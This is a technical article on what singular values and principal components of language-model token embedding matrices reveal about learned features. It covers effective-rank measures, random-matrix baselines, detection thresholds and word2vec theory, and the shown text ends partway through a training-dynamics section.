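# What the singular values and principal components of token embeddings show about learned features

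## The embedding matrix, its singular values and its principal components

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Networks work on numbers, so the model first looks up a vector for each piece of text. Each piece has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training adjusts, and the table of all these vectors is the embedding matrix. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out what trained networks have learned by examining their parts, search this table for features, which are properties that some pieces of text share, such as being plural or being Korean. Singular value decomposition and principal component analysis, two closely related techniques from linear algebra, break the table into directions and rank them by size. Training changes the ranking, often concentrating most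 of the total size in fewer directions. The large directions sometimes correspond to features the model has learned, but the linear algebra does not guarantee this.

### From text to vectors and back

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a token as a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly close to whole words, while tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In their example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. Developers fix the vocabulary before training and give every token an index number.

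The embedding matrix E has V rows, one per token, and d columns, where d is the width of the model. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) examines a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) whose embedding matrix has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, or about 38.6 million numbers. In an example from their draft textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) turn "Thanks for all the" into the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model copies out those four rows. Context comes in only at later layers, so the row for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money, and it can hold only what is true of the token in general, not its meaning in a particular sentence.

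The model has a second table, the unembedding matrix, at its output. The last layer produces a hidden state, a vector h of d numbers. The unembedding matrix turns h into one score (a logit) per token, which is the dot product of h with that token's row. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Some papers call the unembedding matrix the readout, and others call it the language-modelling head.

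Since both tables are V by d, one table can do both jobs. This is called weight tying. Two groups of researchers introduced it in 2017 for an older kind of network, where it improved predictions and saved parameters. The saving can be large, since the two separate tables hold 73.4% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million. GPT-2 ties its weights. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as models that still do, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as models that do not. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their weights, and those with 8 billion or more do not.

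The singular values of a tied model's embeddings mostly describe an unembedding matrix. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared a tied version of OLMo-1B with an untied one. They fitted the best linear map between the tied table and each untied table, then measured cosine similarity token by token (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). The tied table's average similarity was 0.72 to the untied output table and 0.53 to the untied input table. The two versions were trained on different editions of the data, which may have affected the result, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave the same ordering, 0.64 against 0.51.

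Researchers study these tables for practical reasons. Each row of the embedding matrix belongs to a known token, whereas a direction or neuron inside the network has no label, and someone has to run text through the model to guess what it does. Researchers can also read the whole table from the weights file without running the model. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) add in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* that the unembedding matrix allows the same analysis in every architecture. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive steps of training, so researchers can track how the table changes. The Pythia suite has 154 checkpoints for each model, and OLMo has one for every 1,000 steps.

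### The singular value decomposition

Any such table E has a factorisation

$$E = U S V^\top .$$

The V on the right is a matrix, not the vocabulary size. S is a diagonal matrix that holds the singular values, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_d \ge 0$. This descending list is called the spectrum. The columns of U are the left singular vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$, each with one entry per token. The columns of V are the right singular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, each with d entries. Within each set, the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

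The factorisation is easier to read one token at a time. The vector of token t is

$$e_t = s_1\,u_1(t)\,v_1 + s_2\,u_2(t)\,v_2 + \dots + s_d\,u_d(t)\,v_d .$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the model's representation space. Each $u_i$ assigns every token a positive or negative number, and multiplying that number by the singular value $s_i$ gives the token's coordinate along $v_i$. The first direction, $v_1$, is the one along which the token vectors have the largest total squared projection, and $s_1^2$ is that total. Each later direction has the largest total among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared lengths of all the token vectors, so each $s_i^2$ is the part of that sum that lies along $v_i$.

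In an unembedding matrix, a hidden state that points along $v_i$ raises the scores of tokens with positive entries in $u_i$ and lowers the scores of those with negative entries, in proportion to $s_i$. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) uses five lines of code to list the tokens with the highest entries in each left singular vector of three models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the top tokens for the first vector are punctuation and words such as "and", "the" and "to", and those for a later vector are all numbers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several vectors have Korean characters as their top tokens. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the top tokens for the first vector are English spelled with the long s of old print.

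Lists like these are good evidence that some left singular vectors sort tokens into recognisable groups. They are weaker evidence for Miyashita's inference from the Gemma list that the training data contains a large body of digitised old books, because tokens that hardly occur in training can also end up with similar rows. A smaller problem is that the five lines print only one end of each vector. The decomposition fixes $u_i$ and $v_i$ only up to a sign, since flipping both leaves their product unchanged, so either end could be the "top".

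### Six tokens and two features

A vocabulary of six tokens is small enough to do all of this by hand. Take "girl", "girls", "dog", "dogs", "rock" and "rocks", and describe each by two features. Number is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Animacy is +1 for humans, 0 for animals and −1 for things. Suppose that a model of width three has learned these rows:

| Token | Column 1 (number) | Column 2 (animacy) | Column 3 |
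|---|---|---|---|
| girl | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| girls | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| dogs | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| rock | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| rocks | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The three columns are perpendicular to one another, so the singular values are their lengths: √54, √6 and √4, or 7.35, 2.45 and 2. The largest belongs to the third column, which has the same value for every token and so does not distinguish one token from another. It is large only because all six vectors lie well away from the origin on the same side.

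Principal component analysis subtracts the mean row, here (0, 0, 3), from every row and then does the same singular value decomposition on the result. The right singular vectors of the centred table are the principal components, and $s_i^2/V$ is the variance of the tokens along component i. After centring, the toy table has the singular values 2.45, 2 and 0. The first component separates singular from plural, and the second orders the tokens by animacy. "Girl" and "rocks", which are opposite in both features, have a cosine similarity of 0.64 before centring and −1 after it. Real tables often have a long mean row as well, and researchers call the resulting crowding of vectors in one direction anisotropy. *Dimension reduction techniques for the integrative analysis of multi-omics data*, written for biologists, starts from columns that are both centred and scaled to unit variance. With embeddings,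 scaling the columns would change the result, because the scaling depends on which coordinate axes the model happens to use.

The toy table also shows exactly what it means for a model to partition its representation space. Each feature has its own subspace, the subspaces are perpendicular, and the projection of a centred token vector onto a feature's subspace depends only on that feature's value. For example, projecting "dogs" onto the first direction gives +1, as it does for every plural, animate or not.

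Features need not line up with the columns. Rotating all six vectors together turns every column into a mixture of the original columns, but the partition stays the same and the decomposition still finds it. A feature can also take up more than one dimension. If the model had treated humans, animals and things as three unordered kinds, it could have placed them at the corners of a triangle, which takes two dimensions. In general, k unordered values that are equally far apart need k − 1 dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial tokens that each combined five hidden symbols, three with three possible values and two with four. Those symbols need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions, and the learned embedding matrix had about 12 sizeable singular values.

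Principal components match the feature directions only under certain conditions, which the six tokens in the toy case happen to meet. Removing "rocks" from the vocabulary, with the other five vectors unchanged, makes number and animacy correlated among the remaining tokens, because the only inanimate token left is singular. The two feature directions are still perpendicular, but the first principal component rotates about 25 degrees away from the number direction. The components therefore depend on which tokens are in the vocabulary as well as on how the model encodes them.

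The principal components also fail to match the features when the feature directions are not perpendicular. If the animacy direction is at 45 degrees to the number direction, and all six tokens are included again, the first component mixes the two features almost equally. "Girls" lands at one end, "rock" at the other, and "girl" and "rocks" nearly coincide in the middle. Even perpendicular features can't be identified if their singular values are equal, which would happen here if the animacy column were longer by a factor of 1.22. The decomposition would then determine only the plane containing the two features, and any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane would be as correct an answer as the features themselves.

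### Four measures of effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Rank is nearly useless for a trained embedding matrix, because noise alone keeps every singular value above zero. An effective rank estimates how many directions account for most of the matrix's size, and researchers compute it in at least four ways.

The best known measure, the effective rank, comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced it in *The Effective Rank* because they wanted a rank that could take fractional values, so that standard optimisation methods could minimise it. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. The result is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same.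 The participation ratio gives the same results in these two cases, but is calculated from the squares and fourth powers of the singular values. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) explains that it is called stable because a small disturbance of the matrix barely changes it. The last measure is the number of components needed to reach a chosen fraction of the variance, usually 95%.

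An invented spectrum has the singular values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their sum is 16, so their shares of it are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The squares are 64, 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 86, and the fourth powers add up to 4,370.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy effective rank | $\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$, with $p_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$ | 3.67 |
| Participation ratio | $\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2 / \sum_i s_i^4$ | 1.69 |
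| Stable rank | $\sum_i s_i^2 / s_1^2$ | 1.34 |
| Components for 95% of variance | smallest r with $s_1^2 + \dots + s_r^2 \ge 0.95 \sum_i s_i^2$ | 3 |

The ordinary rank is 5. All four measures are correct, but they weight the singular values differently. Squaring makes large singular values count for more, so the participation ratio and the stable rank stay close to 1 when the first value is twice the second. The entropy measure gives small values more weight, so a long tail widens the gap. Adding a hundred singular values of 0.1 to the list contributes barely more than 1% of the total of squares and moves the participation ratio from 1.69 to 1.73, but it raises the entropy effective rank from 3.67 to 25.5. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives the same warning about heavy tails. The warning is quite relevant to embedding matrices, which have hundreds of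 directions and start training as random numbers with a nearly flat spectrum (the random baseline).

The 95% count also has a weakness, because its threshold is arbitrary. In the invented spectrum, the first two components reach 93.0%, so a threshold of 93% would have given 2 instead of 3. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) addresses this by reporting the entropy effective rank and the stable rank alongside the threshold count, and by repeating the calculation on the centred matrix, precautions that few papers on language models take.

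The names also cause confusion. Kulkarni and colleagues follow Roy and Vetterli in using unsquared singular values, then divide by the largest possible rank to compare models of different widths. The invented spectrum would score 0.73 on this measure. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also cite Roy and Vetterli, but they apply the formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, computed from hidden states rather than token embeddings. Those eigenvalues are proportional to squared singular values, and with squares the invented spectrum scores 2.18. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the name "effective rank" for the participation ratio, so the same matrix could have an effective rank of 3.67 in one paper and 1.69 in another.

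Centring is a further choice, and papers do not always mention it. The six-token table shows how much can hang on it:

| Measure | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy effective rank | 2.51 | 1.99 |
| Participation ratio | 1.38 | 1.92 |
| Stable rank | 1.19 | 1.67 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 3 | 2 |

Centring the same six token vectors lowers two of the measures and raises the other two. The entropy measure and the 95% count fall because centring removes a direction. The other two rise because that direction was much larger than the rest. A drop in a model's effective rank during training can therefore mean that the tokens came to differ from one another in fewer ways, or only that their shared mean grew longer. All four measures also ignore overall scale, so doubling the length of every vector leaves them unchanged.

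A low effective rank does not show what the few large directions encode, even when a paper names its measure and removes the mean. Roy and Vetterli prove that their measure does not change when two rows of the matrix are swapped, and the same holds for the other three measures, because a swap leaves every singular value unchanged. If the six rows of the toy table are reassigned to the six tokens at random, the spectrum is identical, the effective rank is still 1.99, and there are still two clean directions, but one of them may now put "girls" and "rock" on one side and "dogs" and "girl" on the other. A matrix with no linguistic structure can therefore have the same spectrum as one that separates number from animacy perfectly.

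The information about features is in the left singular vectors, combined with which token each row represents, and even that can be ambiguous. In the original table, the second left singular vector separates "girls", "dogs" and "rocks" from "girl", "dog" and "rock". This split most obviously matches grammatical number, but it also matches whether a token ends in "s" and whether it is the longer of its pair by one letter.

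## What the spectrum looks like before training

The embedding matrix starts as random numbers, and this random matrix already has a spectrum. We need to know that initial spectrum before we can treat a trained spectrum as evidence of learned features. Measuring it is usually unnecessary, because random matrix theory predicts it from the number of tokens V, the width d and the standard deviation s of the entries.

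### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose that the entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. If V and d are both large and V is the larger, practically all the singular values lie between

$$s\,(\sqrt{V} - \sqrt{d}) \quad\text{and}\quad s\,(\sqrt{V} + \sqrt{d}).$$

This range is the bulk, and singular values above it are outliers. The result behind it is the Marchenko–Pastur law of 1967, which also describes how the singular values are distributed inside the range. With c = d/V, and x for a singular value divided by $s\sqrt{V}$, the density is

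$$\frac{\sqrt{4c - (x^2 - 1 - c)^2}}{\pi c x} .$$

The distribution of the individual entries hardly matters. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) states the law for any independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, and *Neural Spectral Capacity* (2026) notes that this covers standard network initialisations. Strictly, the law describes matrices that grow without limit, but real embedding matrices are large enough for it to apply. For Gaussian matrices of finite size, a bound in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) puts the chance that any singular value falls more than 5s outside the two limits below 1 in 100,000.

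The bulk is narrow because long random columns are nearly perpendicular. Each column of the table has length about $s\sqrt{V}$, and the cosine between two columns is typically about $1/\sqrt{V}$, or 0.004 for GPT-2. If the columns were exactly perpendicular and equally long, every singular value would be $s\sqrt{V}$. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) therefore treats a very tall Gaussian matrix as a scaled orthogonal one. Together, the many small cosines spread the singular values by $s\sqrt{d}$ on either side of $s\sqrt{V}$.

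The participation ratio follows from the same cosines. The squared singular values add up to about $Vd\,s^2$. Their fourth powers add up to the sum of the squared entries of $E^\top E$, which is the d by d table of dot products between columns. Its d diagonal entries are about $V s^2$ each, and the roughly $d^2$ others have a typical size of $\sqrt{V} s^2$. The fourth powers therefore total about $(dV^2 + d^2V)\,s^4$, and

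$$\text{participation ratio} \approx \frac{(Vd)^2}{dV^2 + d^2V} = \frac{d}{1 + d/V} .$$

Two examples are an embedding table with 433 tokens and 120 columns, typical of small experiments with artificial tokens, and GPT-2's embedding table.

| Random baseline | 433 by 120 | 50,257 by 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest singular value | 9.9s | 196s |
| Largest singular value | 31.8s | 252s |
| Entropy effective rank | 115 | 767 |
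| Participation ratio | 94 | 756 |
| Stable rank | 52 | 608 |

At GPT-2's shape the spectrum is nearly flat, with the largest singular value only 1.28 times the smallest. In the small table the ratio is 3.2, so a plot of its singular values slopes clearly downwards before any training. The stable rank is well below the width in both tables because it divides by the largest singular value, which is always at the top of the bulk. The small table's stable rank of 52 out of 120 is due entirely to noise, though it could easily be mistaken for a sign of compression.

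The baseline also depends on the size of the vocabulary. A table of width 768 with 5,000 tokens would start with a participation ratio of 666 instead of 756. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is strongly biased when a matrix has few rows or columns, and proposes a corrected estimator. Without a correction, comparing each model with its own baseline is safer than directly comparing models with vocabularies of different sizes.

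### How large a feature must be to show

In the simplest case, learning a feature moves some tokens along one direction, which adds a rank-one matrix with nonzero singular value θ to the noise. This produces an outlier only if θ exceeds a sharp threshold. Below the threshold, the top of the spectrum looks the same as it would with noise alone. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved a result of this kind for the largest eigenvalue of certain covariance matrices in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005).

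The version for rectangular tables comes from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*. If all sizes are in units of s, their formula puts the square of the outlier at

$$V + d + \theta^2 + \frac{Vd}{\theta^2} .$$

The last two terms have their smallest sum when $\theta^2 = \sqrt{Vd}$. At that point the whole expression equals $(\sqrt{V} + \sqrt{d})^2$, which is the square of the upper edge of the bulk. A signal therefore separates from the bulk only if

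$$\theta > s\,(Vd)^{1/4} .$$

Below this threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge, and its singular vectors are perpendicular to the signal in the limit. The same holds for each of several signals, as long as they are few and unrelated to the noise.

For GPT-2's shape the threshold is about 79s, less than half of even the smallest noise singular value, 196s. The threshold can be this low because the signal adds to noise that already has a size of about 224s along every direction, and the combined size only has to exceed 252s along one direction.

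The threshold is easier to interpret in terms of tokens. A feature that shifts k tokens by the same vector of length a has θ = a√k. Rows of an untrained table typically have length $s\sqrt{d}$, or 27.7s for GPT-2, so we can express the required shift as a fraction of that length.

| Tokens that share the feature | Shift needed for each | Share of a typical row's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79s | 284% |
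| 12 | 22.8s | 82% |
| 100 | 7.9s | 28% |
| 1,000 | 2.5s | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.8s | 3% |

Features are therefore much easier to detect in the spectrum when many tokens share them. A model could distinguish thousands of plural nouns from singular ones with a shift of a few per cent of the random vectors' length, and this would produce an outlier. The same shift applied to the twelve months of the year would not be visible in the spectrum. The months would need a shift of 82% to produce an outlier.

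A feature below the threshold can still be easy to find if the tokens that share it are known. Averaging the rows of the twelve months cancels most of the noise, so a shared shift of only about 11% of a row's length would stand out by three standard deviations. The threshold applies to searches that start from the spectrum, without a list of tokens. The lack of an outlier in the spectrum is therefore poor evidence that a model has not learned a feature, particularly one that belongs to a small group of words.

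Signals just above the threshold can be detected, but their singular vectors may match the true signal poorly. With θ = 100s, the formula gives GPT-2 a top singular value of 254.7s, barely above the edge at 251.9s. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas for the singular vectors then give a cosine of 0.75 between the estimated and true directions in representation space, but only 0.32 between the estimated and true vectors of token scores.

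How much that matters again depends on how many tokens have the feature. If 100 tokens have it, each gets a score more than seven times the typical noise, so a list of the top-scoring tokens would be nearly perfect. If the feature divides the vocabulary in half, the noise is typically larger than the signal in each token's score, and the sign is right for only about 63% of tokens. The outlier is real in both cases, but in the second it would be hard to tell from individual tokens what it encodes.

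Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, recommend a stricter cut-off for recovering a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy. Components just above the edge have such badly rotated singular vectors that including them makes the reconstruction worse. For GPT-2's shape, their cut-off is about 324s, which is 29% above the edge. Because it is designed for reconstruction rather than detection, a singular value of 300s would still be good evidence of structure even though their rule discards it.

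### The same random vectors in running text

So far each token has counted once, because the embedding matrix has one row per token. Many papers instead compute a spectrum from running text. They look up the vector for each of the n positions in a passage and decompose the resulting n by d matrix. A token's row appears in this matrix as often as the token appears in the passage. Repeating a row 400 times has the same effect on the singular values as multiplying a single copy of it by 20.

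Uneven token frequencies make embedded text look low-rank even when the vectors are random. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, start with the token-indicator matrix, which has one column for each position in the text and a single 1 in each column to mark the token. Its squared singular values are the token counts. The stable rank is the sum of these counts divided by the largest, so it equals one over the frequency of the most common token. It was about 26 in a training run of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, which means the most common token made up nearly 4% of the text.

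Davis and Drusvyatskiy then replace the indicators with independent Gaussian vectors. They prove that if the vectors are wide enough, the stable rank of the embedded text is, with high probability, at most slightly more than the same number. The proof uses only the direction of the most common token's vector, which already accounts for that token's share of the total squared length. The actual stable rank can be lower, and in the NanoGPT run the bound was generally loose.

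A random embedding table of GPT-2's shape thus has a stable rank of 608 over its vocabulary, while text embedded with the same table might have a stable rank of 26 or less, even though the model has learned nothing in either case. The top direction of the embedded text may only be the random vector assigned to "the" or a comma.

The rest of the text's spectrum follows token frequency as well. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) assumes that the k-th most common token's frequency is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with α greater than 1, and derives a covariance matrix whose k-th eigenvalue falls off at the same rate. Davis and Drusvyatskiy find that their NanoGPT figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.86, below the assumed range, but they infer it from the most common token alone, so it is weak evidence about the whole distribution. Either way, uneven word frequencies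 alone would produce a smooth power-law spectrum in embedded text.

Deeper layers can lower the stable rank further without any training. Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that in a randomly initialised transformer whose feed-forward layers use ReLU, the activations inside those layers have a stable rank of at most 2π, or about 6.3. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the resulting vectors all point to the same side of the origin and have a large mean. The constant third column in the six-token table had the same effect.

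The two spectra also weight tokens differently. In the spectrum over the vocabulary, an obscure word fragment counts as much as "the", so this spectrum mostly describes rare tokens, which make up most of any large vocabulary. In the spectrum over text, a few hundred common tokens can dominate. Using more text does not remove the randomness of the embedding table. *How Does Attention Help?* models a vocabulary of two classes of tokens with noisy vectors and distinguishes noise due to the finite vocabulary from noise due to the finite sample of text. Even with unlimited text, a signal too weak relative to the vocabulary noise remains undetectable.

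### Estimating the noise in a trained matrix

The developer chooses s, so it is known before training, but after training it has to be estimated from the matrix itself. The standard deviation of all the entries would be too high, since it includes whatever the model has learned. Gavish and Donoho instead divide the median singular value, which a few outliers barely affect, by $\sqrt{V\mu}$, where μ is the median of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution for a matrix of that shape. For GPT-2's table, the divisor is about 224. The edge and the detection threshold can then be calculated from the estimate of s.

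A poor estimate of the noise variance can make singular values from the bulk look like outliers. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined attention weights in 11 trained models. They estimated the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a table as tall as GPT-2's, this would put the edge within about 1% of its correct position. But many attention matrices are square, and for those the estimate is only about a third of what Gavish and Donoho's formula gives. With this estimate and the usual edge, at $(1 + \sqrt{\gamma})^2$ times the variance, about 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would count as outliers. Dewage and colleagues report an average of 1,519 outliers among the 4,096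 singular values of the query matrices in LLaMA-2-7B, or 37%, so many of them may belong to the bulk.

The choice of the median is a convention. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) sets the noise variance from an adjustable quantile of the eigenvalues of a network's activations, and uses the resulting edge to decide which directions to remove. Quantiles near the median gave the best balance between compression and accuracy, while higher ones removed too much. The number of outliers found this way therefore depends partly on the chosen quantile.

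The threshold is approximate even with a careful estimate of s, because the law assumes that all entries have the same variance. The rows of a trained embedding matrix often differ in length, which widens the bulk. Suppose a table of GPT-2's shape is pure noise, but one token in ten has a row three times as long as the others. If s now denotes the standard deviation of the entries in the shorter rows, the median method places the edge at about 335s, while the noise reaches about 366s. Roughly 100 of the 768 singular values would then look like outliers, although the vectors share no features.

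Heavy tails, meaning that very large entries are more common than in a Gaussian distribution, cause a similar problem. A single entry larger than $s(Vd)^{1/4}$ is a rank-one signal above the detection threshold, confined to one token and one column. A finite fourth moment rules this out, because the largest of $Vd$ such entries then grows more slowly than $(Vd)^{1/4}$, but trained weights need not satisfy this condition. Dewage and colleagues call their threshold a diagnostic for this reason, citing earlier work by Martin and Mahoney that found heavy-tailed spectra in many well-trained networks.

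Several methods relax the assumption of equal, independent noise. *ScreeNOT* (2020) allows correlated noise of unknown distribution and estimates the cut-off from the observed singular values. *How Does Attention Help?* fits the bulk of GPT-2's trained table with a generalised law that allows unequal variances. Another baseline comes from shuffling the entries of a trained matrix, which preserves their distribution.

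Even with a more accurate edge, not all the singular values below it would be noise. Dewage and colleagues counted the singular values above their threshold in LLaMA-2-7B's attention matrices, then deleted the same number at random from below it. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 45.8% to 32.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Their threshold was probably too low for these square matrices, so the deleted values probably lay well inside the bulk.

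## Theory: how language statistics set the principal components

Training lifts some singular values of the embedding matrix above the random bulk. For simple models, a theory predicts which ones will rise and which words the corresponding principal components will separate, using only how often words appear near one another. The theory is nearly exact for word2vec, a method for producing word vectors that predates large language models, but it has several gaps for transformers, the networks behind current language models.

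### The matrix that word2vec factorises

Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec in 2013. It slides a window over a text, pulls together the vectors of words that share a window, and pushes apart the vectors of words paired at random. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that two words drawn from the same window are i and j, let $P_i$ be the overall frequency of word i, and let x be the dot product of the two words' vectors. The pair then contributes

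$$P_{ij}\ln(1+e^{-x}) + P_iP_j\ln(1+e^{x})$$

to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^x = P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$. The ideal dot product is therefore the logarithm of how much more often the pair occurs than chance predicts, which linguists call the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Levy and Goldberg derived this result in 2014, in *Neural word embedding as implicit matrix factorization*.

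All the pairs can reach their ideal values only if the vectors have enough dimensions, and in practice they never do. A model with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions can only approximate those values, and Levy and Goldberg's result does not determine which approximation it learns. The least-squares fit to the PMI table is a poor guess, because words that never share a window have a PMI of minus infinity, so pairs that hardly ever occur dominate the fit. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) tried this fit on 2 billion words of Wikipedia in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. The resulting vectors solved 8.4% of the analogies in a standard benchmark (man is to woman as king is to what?), against 68.0% for word2vec.

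Their alternative is to simplify the loss first and then solve it exactly. For small x, $\ln(1+e^{\mp x})$ is close to $\ln 2 \mp x/2 + x^2/8$. Substituting this and completing the square turns each pair's contribution, up to a constant, into

$$\frac{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}{8}\,(x - M_{ij})^2, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{2\,(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)}{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}.$$

In the co-occurrence matrix M, the entry for a pair that occurs twice as often as chance predicts is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. For a pair that never occurs, the entry is −2, while the PMI is minus infinity. M suits least squares because this entry is finite. Karkada and colleagues also reweight the pairs so that each counts equally, which removes the factor in front of the square. They argue that word2vec's own adjustments, such as skipping many occurrences of very common words, have roughly the same effect. If one table E supplies both vectors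 in every pair, the loss is then proportional to $\lVert M - EE^\top\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of M and the dot products.

The minimum follows from the singular value decomposition of E. If E has singular values $s_k$ and left singular vectors $u_k$, then

$$\lVert M - EE^\top\rVert^2 = \lVert M\rVert^2 - 2\sum_k s_k^2\,u_k^\top M u_k + \sum_k s_k^4 .$$

For any given directions, the best choice is $s_k^2 = u_k^\top M u_k$, which leaves a loss of $\lVert M\rVert^2 - \sum_k (u_k^\top M u_k)^2$. This is smallest when the $u_k$ are the eigenvectors of M with the d largest eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, as long as those are positive. With the eigenvectors as the columns of Φ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, the solution is

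$$E = \Phi\sqrt{\Lambda},$$

up to a rotation of all the vectors together. The left singular vectors of the embedding matrix are thus the top eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix, and each singular value is the square root of an eigenvalue. (Karkada and colleagues call these directions principal components, although the derivation does not subtract the mean.) The condition on signs is easy to meet. In their Wikipedia matrix, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues were non-negative, and the model needed only 200.

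The approximation loses little accuracy. Vectors computed directly from the eigenvectors of M solved 66.3% of the analogies, and vectors trained on the simplified loss solved 65.1%. The leading components of the simplified model and of word2vec also match. In both, the words closest to the first component are personal names, those closest to the second concern government, and those closest to the third concern geography. These are common subjects of Wikipedia articles. Warfare appears around the tenth component. The hundredth has no recognisable theme, and its nearest words in word2vec include "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak". Even in the model that fits the theory best, only the early components have an obvious meaning, and they mostly encode topics.

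### How one component grows

The same loss also determines the order in which the components appear. Gradient descent in very small steps, on a quarter of the loss, changes the table at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = (M - EE^\top)\,E .$$

If the left singular vectors of E already match the eigenvectors of M, they stay fixed and each singular value changes independently, at the rate $ds/dt = (\lambda - s^2)\,s$. In terms of the squared singular value $q = s^2$, which is the size of one component (or mode), this becomes

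$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 2q\,(\lambda - q), \qquad q(t) = \frac{\lambda}{1 + (\lambda/q_0 - 1)\,e^{-2\lambda t}} .$$

A mode that starts at a small size $q_0$ first grows exponentially at rate 2λ, then levels off at λ. It reaches half its final size at time $\ln(\lambda/q_0 - 1)/(2\lambda)$. With $q_0 = 0.001$, a mode with λ = 4 reaches half its final size at ln(3999)/8 = 1.04, and a mode with λ = 1 does so at ln(999)/2 = 3.45. At time 1.04, the mode with λ = 1 has reached 0.008, less than 1% of its final size.

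The delay arises because the table appears twice in $EE^\top$, so each mode grows at a rate proportional to its current size. If a model adjusted the dot products directly, each mode would follow $dq/dt = \lambda - q$, and all modes that start near zero would reach half their final size at $t = \ln 2$, about 0.69, whatever their eigenvalues. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli describe the same contrast in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). In their two-layer linear networks, stronger modes develop sooner and in distinct stages, while a one-layer network learns essentially all its modes at the same time.

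A real embedding table starts with random singular vectors, not with the eigenvectors of M. Karkada and colleagues argue that this stops mattering as the starting values shrink towards zero, because the singular vectors line up with the eigenvectors while the modes are still tiny. Their derivation drops some terms, so it is not a full proof. In their experiments, the singular values followed the predicted curves well even from word2vec's standard starting values. Ordinary word2vec showed some mixing between modes. The simplified model learned in cleaner steps, which separate tests traced to its equal weighting of pairs.

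### Why the effective rank can rise or fall

The growth equation explains why some studies report that the effective rank rises during training and others that it falls. In an invented embedding table with 100 directions, suppose M has the eigenvalues 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 for five directions and zero for the other 95. Directions with λ = 0 follow $dq/dt = -2q^2$, so they shrink slowly. The table below gives the participation ratio when every q starts at 0.001 and when every q starts at 1. The second column shows how many modes have passed half their final size when every q starts at 0.001.

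| Time | Modes past half size (small start) | Participation ratio, small start | Participation ratio, large start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.9 | 12.8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

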